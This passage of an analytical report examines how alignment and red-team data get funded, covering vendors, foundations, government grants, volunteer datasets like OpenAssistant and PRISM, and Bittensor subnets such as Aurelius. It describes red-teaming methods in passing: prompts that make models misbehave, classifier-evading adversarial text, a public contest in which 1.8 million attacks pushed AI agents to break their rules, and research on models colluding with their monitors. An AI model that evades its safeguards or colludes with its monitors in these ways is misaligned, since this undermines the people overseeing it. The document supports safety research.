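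Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, reports that the founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale, have also criticised Mercor in public. Mercor's chief executive replied that Chinese clients bring in less than 1% of its revenue and denied helping them to copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Roko's Basilisk puts the share at about 2% for the second quarter. By either figure the trade is small for Mercor so far, but the company plans to open an Asian office next year to win more clients, including Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

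An American lab with a non-exclusive licence can't stop a Chinese lab from buying one too. Exclusive rights to a file give only partial protection, because the vendor's staff can use what they learned to build similar tasks for somebody else. A government can ban sales to some buyers, but this can also change how the vendor sells to the rest. At an exclusivity premium of 4.5, a vendor with seven likely customers would license its data to all of them. If a ban left it with four, it would earn more by selling to only one. Restrictions meant to protect the American lead could therefore reduce sharing among American labs.

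### Benefits that nobody orders

Selling to more labs lets a vendor collect more of what labs gain from a dataset, but the vendor still can't charge the people the data protects. Wide sales also don't show that the data benefits the public. Huxiu describes Chinese vendors who publish tests that leading models fail, then sell practice material for those tests. Some of the tests are unfair because their graders are so rigid that a model can solve the problem in a reasonable way and still score zero. Vendors can easily sell this material to many labs, because every lab with an embarrassing score wants it, but it may do little for the people who use the models.

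A larger market can sometimes make useful safety data profitable to produce. Suppose a dataset costs $1 million to make, is worth $100,000 to each lab and would save the public $5 million in harm. Six American labs would pay at most $600,000 in total. Adding six Chinese labs could bring the total to $1.2 million, enough to get the dataset made, and the public would gain from more careful models in both countries. If the data were worth half as much to each lab, the vendor would still be $400,000 short after selling to all twelve.

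## What have philanthropy and government paid for?

Foundations and governments can pay for data that protects people who will never be a vendor's customers. Their budgets for AI safety have grown very quickly since 2024, but most of the money goes to organisations and research projects. Funders seldom say how much of a grant is for data.

### Who gives, and how much

Coefficient Giving, a US grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gives far more to AI safety than anyone else. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, started funding AI safety only in 2026.

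The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a grant programme, with other governments, foundations and AI companies. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the smaller AI Safety Fund with several philanthropists, and the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, now manages it. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Wendy Schmidt and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, asks researchers for proposals on trustworthy AI.

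In October 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), in partnership with Open Philanthropy, awarded $10.9 million for research on safe AI systems. In August 2025, the NSF and NVIDIA promised the Allen Institute for AI $152 million to build open models for science.

The table uses the funders' own figures, including those in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, and the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

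| Funder | Amount | Period | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168 million | 2024 | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | 2025 | The same |
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion (expected) | 2026 | The same |
| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million (being finalised) | 2026 | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI model safety and effects on young people |
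| Alignment Project | £27 million | First round, launched July 2025 | 60 research projects |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Since October 2023 | Safety research and independent tests |
| Schmidt Sciences | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to over $5 million, per grant | 2026 call | Research on trustworthy AI |
| NSF and NVIDIA | $75 million and $77 million | Five years from 2025 | Open AI models for science |

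*When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) estimated that the world probably spent less than $400 million a year on alignment. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Coefficient's includes security work and efforts to bring people into the field. Coefficient's technical safety team made just over $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

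### How much of it buys data?

These announcements don't show how much money went to datasets, because the funders don't separate data from salaries and computing. The closest available figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, which reports that 68% of Open Philanthropy's $28 million in recorded technical safety grants for 2024 (about $19 million) went to evaluations and benchmarking. This is weak evidence, since the site is summarising somebody else's analysis on a web forum, and $28 million is only a sixth of what Coefficient says it committed that year across its wider portfolio. Evaluation grants also pay for the people who design and run the tests, who may cost more than the test questions.

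Project descriptions give some indication of how much of this funding pays for data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients who share just over $5 million, and four of the project titles mention benchmarks or evaluations. The three projects that the UK AI Security Institute highlights from its 60 are an AI system designed to be safe, economic theory about incentives and a more predictable training method, none of which is mainly a dataset. Coefficient Giving's $68 million grant to Epoch AI will expand its "benchmarking and data work", but much of the data Epoch publishes is about the AI industry and would not help to train a model to behave well.

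The OpenAI Foundation has a large dataset programme, but it is in health. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than $125 million to create and preserve scientific datasets. They argue that some valuable datasets may never exist because "no individual institution has enough incentive or capacity to fund them", which is the public goods argument. One grantee will measure how the body absorbs and distributes small molecules. Another will try to acquire and publish the regulatory files of abandoned drugs, so that other teams don't repeat the same failures.

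The same argument applies to alignment data, but the foundation describes its plans for AI safety differently. Taylor says in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the money for model safety will support independent testing, industry standards and foundational research. Testing will need data, so some of the money will presumably pay for data indirectly. Health data is also easier for an AI company's foundation to give away, because it makes models more useful to biologists without revealing to competitors how OpenAI trains its models.

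### Volunteers and researchers

The best-known alignment dataset made without commercial customers cost very little. In early 2023 LAION, a German non-profit, organised OpenAssistant to give everyone the kind of conversations that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT. Volunteers did small tasks on a website, such as writing an opening message, replying as the user or the assistant, or ranking replies. A message could have several replies, so each conversation grew into a tree.

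More than 13,500 volunteers wrote 161,443 messages in 35 languages and gave 461,292 quality ratings. The organisers published the data under the Apache 2.0 licence. If we assume five minutes per message and a wage of $15 an hour, paying the volunteers to write the messages would have cost about $200,000. Companies donated the computing power.

Within weeks, researchers at the University of Washington used 9,846 of the conversations to train a chatbot called Guanaco. They found that it performed better than one trained on a general-purpose set of 450,000 examples. But the volunteers were far from representative of the public. Of those who answered a survey, about nine in ten were men, and the median age was 26. The organisers declared the project finished in October 2023.

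PRISM, from 2024, took more care to recruit varied raters and record who they were. Hannah Rose Kirk of the University of Oxford and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in or living in 75 countries, asked about their backgrounds and values, and had them talk to 21 language models. The participants scored the models' answers from 1 to 100 in 8,011 conversations. Each score is linked to the survey of the person who gave it, so researchers can study who disagrees with whom. The project's funders included Meta, Microsoft, Open Philanthropy and the NSF.

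The text that participants wrote for PRISM has a CC BY licence, but the models' answers are for non-commercial use only. Researchers have used the dataset to train and test reward models that adapt to individual users. The participants' time was probably a small part of the cost, so a funder that paid only for "data" would have left most of the cost uncovered. If each participant was paid £10 for an hour (again an assumption), the total would be £15,000, much less than a year's salary for one of the researchers.

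### A charity and a vendor

Redwood Research, a non-profit that relied heavily on Open Philanthropy grants, instead hired a vendor. It wanted a classifier that would almost never miss a description of violence against a person or animal. Surge AI's *AI Alignment Research* describes the target as 99.999% reliability, when 95% or 99% was normal.

Surge's labellers had to write passages that a human would recognise as violent but the classifier would score below 5%. Redwood trained the classifier on these passages and sent back the improved version for the next round. Surge found that people with a background in creative writing, some understanding of AI and a lot of patience did best. It delivered "thousands and thousands" of examples but doesn't state a price or a licence.

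Each round made the next example harder to get. Redwood reported in 2022 that contractors working without special software needed 20 minutes to fool the classifier before this kind of training and 44 minutes afterwards. At $30 an hour, the labour cost of one new example would have risen from $10 to $22. The charity's money also gave a young vendor practice in red-teaming, a service the vendor later sold to labs.

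In March and April 2025 the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute collected attacks on a much larger scale. They invited the public to make 22 AI agents break their rules in 44 scenarios, and sponsors, including several labs, provided $171,800 in prizes. Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 worked. The prizes came to about 10 cents per attack, or just under $3 per successful one, not counting the staff and computing needed to run the contest. The organisers turned the best attacks into a test and ran it on 19 models. They keep the test private, so it is closer to a club good than OpenAssistant, although the government helped to pay for it.

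### The Protein Data Bank

The best precedent for a lasting public dataset is the Protein Data Bank, a biology archive that opened in 1971 at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States with seven protein structures. It now holds more than 240,000, and anyone can use them for any purpose. Research grants and company budgets pay for the experiments that determine the structures, while the archive checks and stores the results. The NSF, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy fund the American part of the archive.

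Scientists didn't always share their structures willingly. In 1989 the International Union of Crystallography called on authors to deposit their coordinates when they published, but let them withhold the coordinates from release for up to a year. Leading journals ended the delay in the late 1990s, so scientists who wanted credit for a discovery had to give away the data behind it.

A 2017 study from Rutgers University put the American archive's operating cost at $6.9 million a year and the cost of repeating all the experiments at about $12 billion, or roughly $100,000 per structure. Rutgers hosts the archive, so it had an interest in a high replacement estimate. Replacement cost is also a poor measure of value, because nobody would pay to repeat every experiment. Even so, a year of maintaining the archive cost only about 0.06% of the estimated cost of recreating it.

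Nobody in 1971 was planning to train AI on the data. Almost 50 years later, Google DeepMind used about 170,000 structures to train AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. At $100,000 each, the experiments behind those structures cost about $17 billion, but DeepMind got the data for free. It later published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Mahajan and Trefethen also credit CASP, a regular competition that tests prediction methods fairly by using proteins whose structures aren't yet public.

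*Unlocking AI for All* (Frazier, 2024) proposed public data banks for AI and asked who should host them, who should have access and on what conditions. Scientists run the Protein Data Bank, companies may use it, and nobody has to pay or share what they build. A bank of red-team data could hardly offer access on such open terms.

A more important difference is that alignment data such as preference comparisons goes out of date as new models come out, while a protein's shape stays the same. And the deposit rule worked because scientists needed to publish in journals. AI labs don't, so a funder can require openness from its own grantees but has no similar power over a lab.

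### Who pays for the second year?

Donors like to fund new projects, and a new dataset makes a better announcement than a corrected old one. OpenAssistant had no budget for permanent staff, and it stopped collecting data within a year of its first release. Public programmes can be just as short-lived. The UK AI Security Institute first said that applications for the Alignment Project's next round would open in the summer. In *The Alignment Project*, the institute now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to make other academic grants.

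Upkeep costs vary enormously between datasets. Suppose a set of preference comparisons costs $500,000 and half of it goes out of date each year. Keeping it current would cost $250,000 a year, or half the original cost, while annual upkeep for the protein archive is well under a thousandth of its original cost. If a foundation budgets only for storage and a part-time manager, the comparisons will be preserved but will go out of date.

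Tests have a similar problem. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, warns that testers need to learn from previous rounds instead of starting from scratch each time. In the first half of 2026 it made five grants to help regulators test models and to make testing institutions more durable.

Some datasets aren't worth maintaining, however. OpenAssistant showed that volunteers could collect usable conversations and that a small set could train a good chatbot. Updating it would have taken much more than the volunteers' time, and by then models could write better answers than most volunteers. When the work needs to continue, longer grants are probably the best remedy. Coefficient's grant to Epoch AI runs for three years, and a planned grant of more than $70 million to Redwood would cover two.

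### Paying for what labs would have bought

A donor may also save labs money without increasing the total amount of data. In the earlier model, five labs voluntarily buy and share a total of 10,000 data points at $10 each. If a donor gives them 4,000, they cut their own purchases to 6,000. The total is still 10,000, and the donor has in effect given the labs $40,000.

The donor increases supply only after replacing everything the labs would have bought. To reach the 29,200 points that would be best for the five labs, the donor has to pay for all 29,200 points, at $292,000. The labs would have bought 10,000 of those anyway, so the donor adds only 19,200, at about $15.20 each instead of $10.

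This waste matters less when the public has more at stake. If society's total stake is ten times the labs' combined stake, the efficient amount is about 136,000 points. The donor would spend $1.36 million, and only $100,000 of it, about 7%, would replace lab spending. Displacement is therefore a bigger concern for donors when they fund ordinary preference data than when they fund a test for a rare catastrophe.

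People cut their contributions somewhat less than the model predicts. In a 1993 experiment, the economist James Andreoni took money from players and put it into a common fund on their behalf. For each dollar taken, the players reduced their voluntary contributions by about 71 cents. That is still a large reduction, and a company with a budget to defend might come closer to the full dollar.

The record for alignment data is limited but fairly encouraging. Meta helped pay for PRISM, then collected and released the much larger Community Alignment dataset. PRISM may have shown that the larger project was worth doing. Public money can also attract lab money, as with OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project, though OpenAI might have spent it on outside research anyway.

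### Choosing without a price

A lab that buys useless data finds out when its model fails to improve, and stops buying. A foundation may never find out that the data it funded is useless, because publications and downloads don't show whether any model became safer. Grants described by research topic are particularly hard to judge. TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026) reports that Ohio State University researchers have received more than $800,000 from Coefficient for work on subjects such as agents' unintended behaviour and models that collude with the systems monitoring them. Such work may produce good data, but there will be no repeat purchases to show it.

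Funders have other ways to check. Schmidt Sciences tells applicants that a proposed test won't be competitive without a credible argument that it measures what it is supposed to and will keep doing so when developers optimise for it. A funder can also pay for a few hundred examples and have somebody train on them before paying for the rest. This costs little and identifies well-regarded datasets that nobody would end up using.

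Prices would mislead a donor in some of the most important cases. The earlier $30 million dataset was worth only $4 million to each of five labs but $40 million to outsiders. A foundation that waited for the labs to show enough interest would have turned it down. Donors are useful here because they can ignore the market, but that also makes their mistakes harder to detect.

### A few large donors

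The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, roughly estimates that one funder, Coefficient, accounted for nearly three quarters of the listed giving in 2025. That share is expected to fall to about 56% in 2026 because two other funders have grown quickly. The OpenAI Foundation goes from nothing to an estimated $250 million, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, goes from $60 million to $350 million. The estimates count some money twice, when one funder gives to another.

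With so few funders, a handful of people can decide which gaps are worth filling, and a kind of data they overlook may get no money. Coefficient says it sees part of its job as helping to create organisations that it thinks should exist but don't. It also says that staff time is the main limit on its work.

Small funders that take applications from strangers can correct some of this. EA Funds expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to projects it wouldn't have known to ask for. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* gives the example of $143,000 that four people gave in 2023 to start the research group Timaeus. The group later merged into Resolution, an alignment organisation for which Coefficient has approved $160 million. That is a success for small donors, though the work could grow to that size only after Coefficient, the largest donor, agreed to fund it.

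Coefficient Giving also draws on more donors than it used to. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports more than $200 million, across all its causes, from donors other than Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Concentrating funding also has some advantages. One funder with a good overview can avoid paying for the same rubric twice and make a large bet on the best team when one excellent dataset would be enough for everybody.

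New donors may not make the funding more independent, because much of their money will come from the AI industry. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a forecast by Coefficient's chief executive that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. Stan worries that outside scrutiny of AI companies will depend on their valuations. It makes some sense for safety funding to grow with the industry, but if share prices fell, grants could shrink while the models already in use still needed testing.

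## Can networks that pay in tokens produce alignment data?

A network that pays in tokens can start producing data without a customer or a donor, because it creates new units of its own cryptocurrency to pay the people who do the work. Issuing them costs the network almost nothing but dilutes existing holders, much as a start-up dilutes its shareholders when it pays staff in new shares.

Bittensor is the largest network of this kind for AI work. According to *Emissions*, in Bittensor's documentation, the network issues 0.5 TAO, its currency, every 12 seconds, or about 3,600 a day. It has issued about 11.2 million TAO so far, so a year at this rate adds about 12% to the total. If the network's total value stayed the same over that year, each TAO would lose about a tenth of its value. Holders who help run the network receive some of the new tokens, so the loss falls mainly on those who don't.

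Dilution works like a tax, because every holder pays in proportion to what they own and none can free-ride on the others. But holders can avoid it by selling, and people don't have to own TAO to be protected by alignment data. The funding therefore lasts only as long as investors expect the tokens to be worth something later.

### From scores to payments

Bittensor has about 128 subnets, each with its own task and token. Miners do the task and validators score their work, under rules the subnet's owner writes. Investors can stake tokens on a validator, which means committing them in return for a share of the validator's earnings. The more stake a validator has, the more its scores count.

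On a typical subnet, a procedure called Yuma Consensus turns the scores into payments every 72 minutes. For each miner, it finds the highest score that validators with about half the stake support, and cuts any higher score down to that level. Bittensor's documentation gives an example with three validators:

| | Stake | Miner 1 | Miner 2 | Miner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator 1's scores | 40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
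| Validator 2's scores | 35 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Validator 3's scores | 25 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Highest score that counts | | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Share of the miners' pay | | 26.1% | 41.0% | 32.8% |

Without the cap, Miner 1 would have received 33.5%, mostly because of Validator 1's generous score. The cap makes it harder for one validator to direct extra tokens to a friend. But it also cuts Validator 3's score for Miner 3 from 0.70 to 0.30, and would do so even if only Validator 3 had read the work carefully.

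By default, the subnet's owner receives 18% of its new tokens, miners receive 41%, and validators and their backers receive 41%. Since October 2026, owners have been able to change the split within limits. Bittensor's *Releases* lists these limits as at most 33% for the owner, at most 50% for validators, and at least 33% for miners.

### How subnets compete for new tokens

Until February 2025, Bittensor's largest validators decided how to divide new TAO among the subnets. Each subnet's share now depends on the market price of its own token, averaged over time. Bittensor reduces a subnet's share if the subnet withholds pay from its miners. According to *TaoFlow Is Gone as Bittensor Ships Its Biggest Emission Mechanism Overhaul Yet*, an article in TAO Daily, a newsletter about the network, validators or Bittensor's governing group can also reduce the share of a subnet that only pretends to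 do its task.

Bittensor then applies what it calls an emission gate. A subnet with share s keeps the fraction

1 / (1 + (θ/s)³)

where θ is normally the share of the 32nd-ranked subnet. Bittensor scales the results so that they add up to 100%. A subnet with twice the share θ keeps 89% of it, and one with half of θ keeps 11%. A fourfold difference in share before the gate therefore becomes a 32-fold difference after it.

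The gate dates from July 2026. Bittensor admitted in *The V440 Upgrade* (2026) that before then, a subnet nobody used still received a share of every block of new tokens. It estimated that the gate would raise the top eight subnets' combined share from 32.8% to 52.7%.

This is a problem for alignment data that a subnet gives away, because traders buy tokens in the hope of a return. A free safety dataset might protect many people yet give nobody a reason to buy the subnet's token. The token's price would then be low, leaving the subnet a small share, and the gate would take most of that. Tokens can pay for work long before the first sale, but only if someone expects a sale, or at least expects other traders to want the token.

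Prices are also a poor guide to a subnet's work because many of the tokens trade in small pools. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026) covers 406 days of trading. Adding TAO to a pool raises the price of the subnet's token by roughly twice the percentage increase in the pool's TAO, so reinvesting 50 TAO raises the price by about 2% in a pool of 5,000 TAO and by 0.2% in a pool of 50,000, whatever the subnet has produced.

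Bittensor halved the rate at which it issues TAO in December 2025. Maymin found that the smallest third of subnets outperformed the largest third by an average of 1.17% a day before the halving and 0.51% a day afterwards. If prices depended only on the quality of subnets' work, the halving should have made little difference to this gap. Maymin, who co-owns a project on Bittensor, also found that trading costs would exceed the gains for anyone investing $100,000 to exploit it.

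### One subnet's daily budget

In a snapshot in Bittensor's documentation, Targon, a large subnet, received 0.0377 of the 0.5 TAO in each block, or about 7.5%. At 7,200 blocks a day, that is 271 TAO. This TAO goes into the market for Targon's token, where it supports the price, rather than directly to miners. The network pays participants in newly issued Targon tokens. Targon issued one token per block, each worth 0.0566 TAO, so a day's pay was 7,200 tokens, or about 408 TAO, of which miners received 41%.

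The table converts these amounts into dollars. TAO was worth about $345 in March 2026, according to Maymin. EconoTimes' *Bittensor (TAO) Near $153 as Price Stays Below Four Moving Averages* gives $181 for 2 December and $153 six days later. The last row shows the result if TAO's price halved from $181 and Targon's token kept its value in TAO.

| Price of TAO | TAO entering Targon's market, per day | Pay for all participants, per day | Miners' part |
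|---|---|---|---|
| $345 | $94,000 | $141,000 | $58,000 |
| $181 | $49,000 | $74,000 | $30,000 |
| $90.50 | $25,000 | $37,000 | $15,000 |

Miners pay for computing and labour in ordinary money, so their costs don't fall when the token's price does. When the price halves, some miners leave and others look for cheaper ways to get the same score. A subnet that needs months of steady work from experts can't promise them a stable wage unless it has another source of funding.

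The network uses most of Targon's TAO to buy back Targon tokens, about 0.52 tokens for each one it pays out. If every recipient sold immediately, other traders would have to buy the remaining 0.48 of each token to keep the price steady. At $181 per TAO, that would cost them about $35,000 a day.

### Aurelius's first design

Aurelius, on Subnet 37, is a direct attempt to use this system to produce alignment data. Its founder, Austin McCaffrey, had worked in sales and business development in the crypto industry. According to TAO Daily's *Dissecting the Coolest AI Alignment Model Built by Aurelius’ Ecosystem*, Aurelius took over the subnet from another Bittensor developer, Macrocosmos. McCaffrey wrote on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI alignment, that Aurelius aims to collect data on misalignment and distribute it to researchers and model developers.

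Aurelius' *Protocol Architecture* describes the original 2025 design. A miner writes a prompt that makes a chosen model misbehave, such as the fake courtroom rehearsal for the travel agency's chatbot. The miner runs the prompt, scores the answer with automatic tools such as a toxicity classifier, and submits the result. Validators run the same prompt on the same model, check the scores, and judge whether the failure is meaningful enough to go into a dataset. A body called the Tribunate writes the rubric, approves the tools, and adjusts the rewards.

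Validators can rerun the prompt to confirm that the failure is real before the network pays for it, which solves part of Arrow's problem with buying information unseen. They also have to decide whether the failure matters, which is much harder. According to TAO Daily's *Aurelius (Subnet 37) Analyzes the Case for Decentralized AI Alignment*, miners attacked a single open model at launch, and validators relied on standard moderation tools.

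Aurelius' *The Scarcity of Alignment Datasets* makes a reasonable case that alignment data is scarce, pointing out that labs keep most of their red-team data private and that few open datasets get regular updates. Many independent attackers may also find failures that a small team with one way of working would miss.

### Paying for quality without an answer key

Nobody has a complete list of the ways a language model can fail, so a network can't check alignment data against a reference, as the ImageNet team could when it looked up what a Burmese cat looks like. The network has to pay for whatever its validators score highly, and miners will look for the cheapest way to earn those scores.

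Suppose a person needs an hour and $50 to invent a new attack, while a language model can write 1,000 variations on an old one for $1. If validators reject 99% of the variations as duplicates, the remaining ten still earn rewards and have cost the miner 10 cents each. Ordinary vendors' contractors also pad their deliveries, but a vendor can stop working with them, whereas an anonymous miner can return under another name. In July 2026 Bittensor introduced a deposit for miners, which should make returning more expensive.

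Validators can also avoid work by copying scores that others have published. Yuma Consensus rewards agreement, so a copier can look like a reliable judge. Bittensor pays validators more for recognising good miners before other validators do, and subnets can keep scores secret temporarily so that copiers see only old ones. These measures help less where the same miners stay on top for weeks, because old scores are nearly as good as new ones.

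A worse problem than copying is that validators with more than half the stake can set the consensus score for every miner and direct the miners' pay to accounts they control. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) used 6.7 million daily records from 64 subnets to measure how few wallets this would take. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority.

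The 90% figure overstates how concentrated control was, because most wallets belonged to miners, who don't need much stake. Among validators alone, the top 1% held a median of 66%. But one person can own several wallets, so collusion may require fewer people than wallets.

Lui and Sun also found that miners' pay correlated at about 0.5 to 0.8 with their stake but at only 0.1 to 0.3 with their trust scores. A trust score reflects agreement among validators, so it isn't an independent measure of quality. Both researchers work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, and their data end the day before Bittensor changed how it divides tokens among subnets. The figures are the best evidence on whether Bittensor pays for good work, but they may not describe the network in late 2026.

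Large token holders have some reason not to cheat, since their tokens would lose value if traders found out. This incentive is weakest for data whose faults are hard to see.

Bittensor plans an option called Null Consensus, which would base miners' pay on the scores of the validator with the most stake and pay all validators in proportion to their stake. Validators would gain nothing by copying each other's scores, but the option wouldn't directly reward careful judgment either. Miners would depend on one judge, as they would at an ordinary vendor.

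### What peer prediction can guarantee

In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a way to reward honest judgments that nobody can check. Their peer-prediction method pays each judge according to how well their report predicts another judge's. If you expect the other judges to be honest, and you know how their judgments tend to relate to yours, you earn the most by being honest too.

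Paying validators simply for agreeing doesn't reward careful reading. Suppose one submission in five shows a real failure, and two validators who read carefully are each right 90% of the time, making their mistakes independently. They agree on 82% of submissions (0.9² + 0.1²). If both report "no failure" every time without reading anything, they agree on 100% and earn more, even though they miss every real failure.

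In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a scheme that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. It estimates this by comparing the validators' reports on different submissions. In the example, each careful validator reports a failure 26% of the time, so their reports on different submissions match 61.5% of the time (0.26² + 0.74²). The average reward, as a fraction of the maximum, is then

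careful reading: 0.82 − 0.615 = 0.205

always giving the same answer: 1 − 1 = 0

Under the scheme's assumptions, validators can't earn more than they would by reading carefully and reporting what they find. But those assumptions rule out validators basing matching reports on something other than the content. Suppose both validators report a failure whenever the prompt has an even number of characters. Their reports match on every submission they share and about half the time across different submissions, so each earns 0.5, more than twice the honest reward.

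This can happen even if validators don't conspire. If they all run the same moderation tool, as Aurelius's validators did at launch, they will agree on its mistakes as readily as on its correct answers. Peer prediction can make guessing unprofitable, and it rewards careful reading when validators have no easier way to agree, but it can't show that their shared opinion is right or that the rubric measures anything useful. Yuma Consensus doesn't subtract chance agreement, so even this limited guarantee doesn't apply to it.

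Aurelius' *Frequently Asked Questions* lists another safeguard, testing validators on control cases with known answers. Hidden quizzes have worked for vendors such as Surge, provided workers can't tell them from ordinary tasks. But somebody has to decide the right answers to the difficult cases. The Tribunate, which monitors the validators, began as a centralised body, so quality still depends on a group's judgment, which contributors and buyers have to trust.

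### Birthday cake and gibberish

A competition that Aurelius set up with Macrocosmos in 2026 shows how miners could exploit even a fairly simple scoring rule. According to Macrocosmos' *Aurelius Steering Competition*, each miner submits a list of 3,840 numbers, which the organisers add to the internal state of Gemma 3, an open Google model, while it writes. The numbers are meant to make the model express a given concept, such as birthday cake or a positive mood. An automatic detector checks the model's answers to a sample of prompts, 150 by default, and the best submission in each round wins the whole reward.

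If the detector were the only test, a miner could score well by pushing the model so hard that it produced gibberish about cake. So the organisers now have the unmodified model judge whether each answer makes sense, and incoherent answers score zero. They also replaced an earlier penalty with a rule that lowers the score as the push gets stronger. The coherence check is unreliable, since it rejects about 15% to 20% of the unmodified model's ordinary answers.

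These repairs were possible because anyone can see that gibberish is a bad answer. A flaw in a rule for scoring honesty may go unnoticed for much longer, because a false answer can be as coherent as a true one.

A commenter on LessWrong raised a related objection when Aurelius published its first white paper. If AI attackers became good enough to manipulate both the models and the human judges, people might no longer be able to give the feedback they intended. The commenter asked how the incentives could work then, even in principle, and whether the project would only replace the problem of aligning AI with that of aligning Aurelius.

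McCaffrey replied that miners compete against models, not against validators, and that validators would reward whatever the protocol designates as valuable. The founder then asked how researchers would define a valuable output. This clarifies the contest but doesn't answer the commenter, who was asking how people could define and judge value reliably under pressure. Attackers that powerful are a more distant concern than duplicate prompts, but both problems arise because payment depends on judgments that the person being paid can influence.

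### The turn to simulated worlds

In 2026 Aurelius changed its approach. Its new white paper, which Aurelius summarised on LessWrong, proposes simulated worlds in which AI agents act with incomplete knowledge and face the consequences. Participants compete to improve these environments and the models that simulate them, and records of the agents' decisions become training data. Aurelius argues that cooperation evolved in nature because it was the best strategy, so a model trained in similar conditions should learn to consider other agents' interests.

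Moving from a collection of failures to detailed examples of moral reasoning makes sense, given Kutasov and colleagues' results with Claude. But they tested their data by training models on it, while Aurelius's summary gives no experimental results. Aurelius claims that the method could in principle align models of any capability, and asks readers how to check whether the data works, other than by scores on standard tests.

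The designer of an environment also chooses which behavior it rewards. If cooperation is always the best long-term strategy in the simulation, a model might learn to cooperate for the reward, and the data wouldn't show how it behaves when betrayal would earn a higher reward.

A network could pay participants according to how much their data improves a trained model, which would give it something closer to an answer key. This would require a separate training run for each serious submission. Participants would also optimise for the tests used to measure improvement, so the network would need hidden tests and someone to maintain them.

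### What Aurelius has published and earned

There is little public evidence of Aurelius' output. Its *Data Access* says the project will offer dashboards, downloadable datasets and a programming interface, but doesn't name a released dataset or anyone who has used one. According to TAO Daily's summary of an interview soon after launch, McCaffrey said that the early results could already go into open datasets. There could be a small release that these accounts don't mention, but by comparison, outside researchers were training a chatbot on OpenAssistant's conversations within weeks.

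The steering competition does produce public material, since its rules make submissions visible after a day and the scoring code is open. Directions that make a model talk about cake have little direct safety value, but TAO Daily's *Apex x Aurelius* reports that the organisers hope to move on to deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

McCaffrey planned to earn money by testing AI models for businesses and expected the first revenue within a year of the launch interview. TAO Daily's later report on the competition still described the commercial case as early, and neither article mentions a paying customer. Aurelius may restrict access to some datasets or tools, although it promises to keep the core data available for scientific use. Charging businesses would help support the token, but it would also make part of the output a club good.

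The steering competition shows that the project was active in mid-2026, and its token was still trading at the end of August. The cryptocurrency tracker CoinGecko then valued the 4.7 million tokens in circulation at $4.1 million, or about 87 cents each, 73% below their peak price. But trading doesn't prove that miners were still producing data. *Bittensor Cleans House*, an undated blog post, reports that Bittensor paused emissions to more than 50 subnets that lacked working code or weren't paying miners, but it doesn't list them. It is therefore uncertain whether Aurelius was still producing alignment data in December.

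At 87 cents each, 7,200 new tokens a day would be worth about $6,300, of which miners would receive about $2,600 under the default split. Ten weeks of that pay would exceed all the prize money in Gray Swan's contest with the UK AI Security Institute. Selling that many tokens would lower the price, so miners would earn less than this. Even so, the pay is large enough that we should expect some useful data if the scoring works.

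### Emissions and revenue

Bittensor as a whole depends heavily on its subsidy. At $181 per TAO, it issues about $238 million worth of TAO a year. *State of Bittensor*, by the crypto broker FalconX, cites an estimate by the data company Artemis that the network earns more than $17 million a year, with several subnets above $1 million each. The TAO issued appears to be worth about 14 times the network's revenue, though the comparison is rough because the revenue estimate is from earlier in 2026.

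Many young companies also spend far more than they earn, but Bittensor's subsidy will halve again once the network has issued a total of 15.75 million TAO, which would take about three and a half years at the current rate. By then, subnets will need more paying customers or a much higher token price to keep the same budget. Bittensor is preparing a system that would let customers destroy some of a subnet's tokens in exchange for dollar-valued credits for its services. Sales would then offset part of the dilution, giving token holders a direct interest in finding customers.

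Other subnets pay for adversarial data. TAO Daily's *Difference Between Trishool (SN23) and Aurelius (SN37)* describes Trishool, where miners submit prompts intended to expose faults such as deception and overconfidence, and validators run them with an automated testing agent called Petri. Trishool has much the same problem as Aurelius in finding someone to pay for the results. Yanez, on Subnet 54, makes synthetic data for detecting financial crime, according to a guest post that Macrocosmos published. Banks already pay to catch criminals and can check a detector's results against cases they later confirm, so Yanez's token holders have a better chance of finding a buyer who can tell whether the data works.

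## What if publishing the data does harm or destroys its value?

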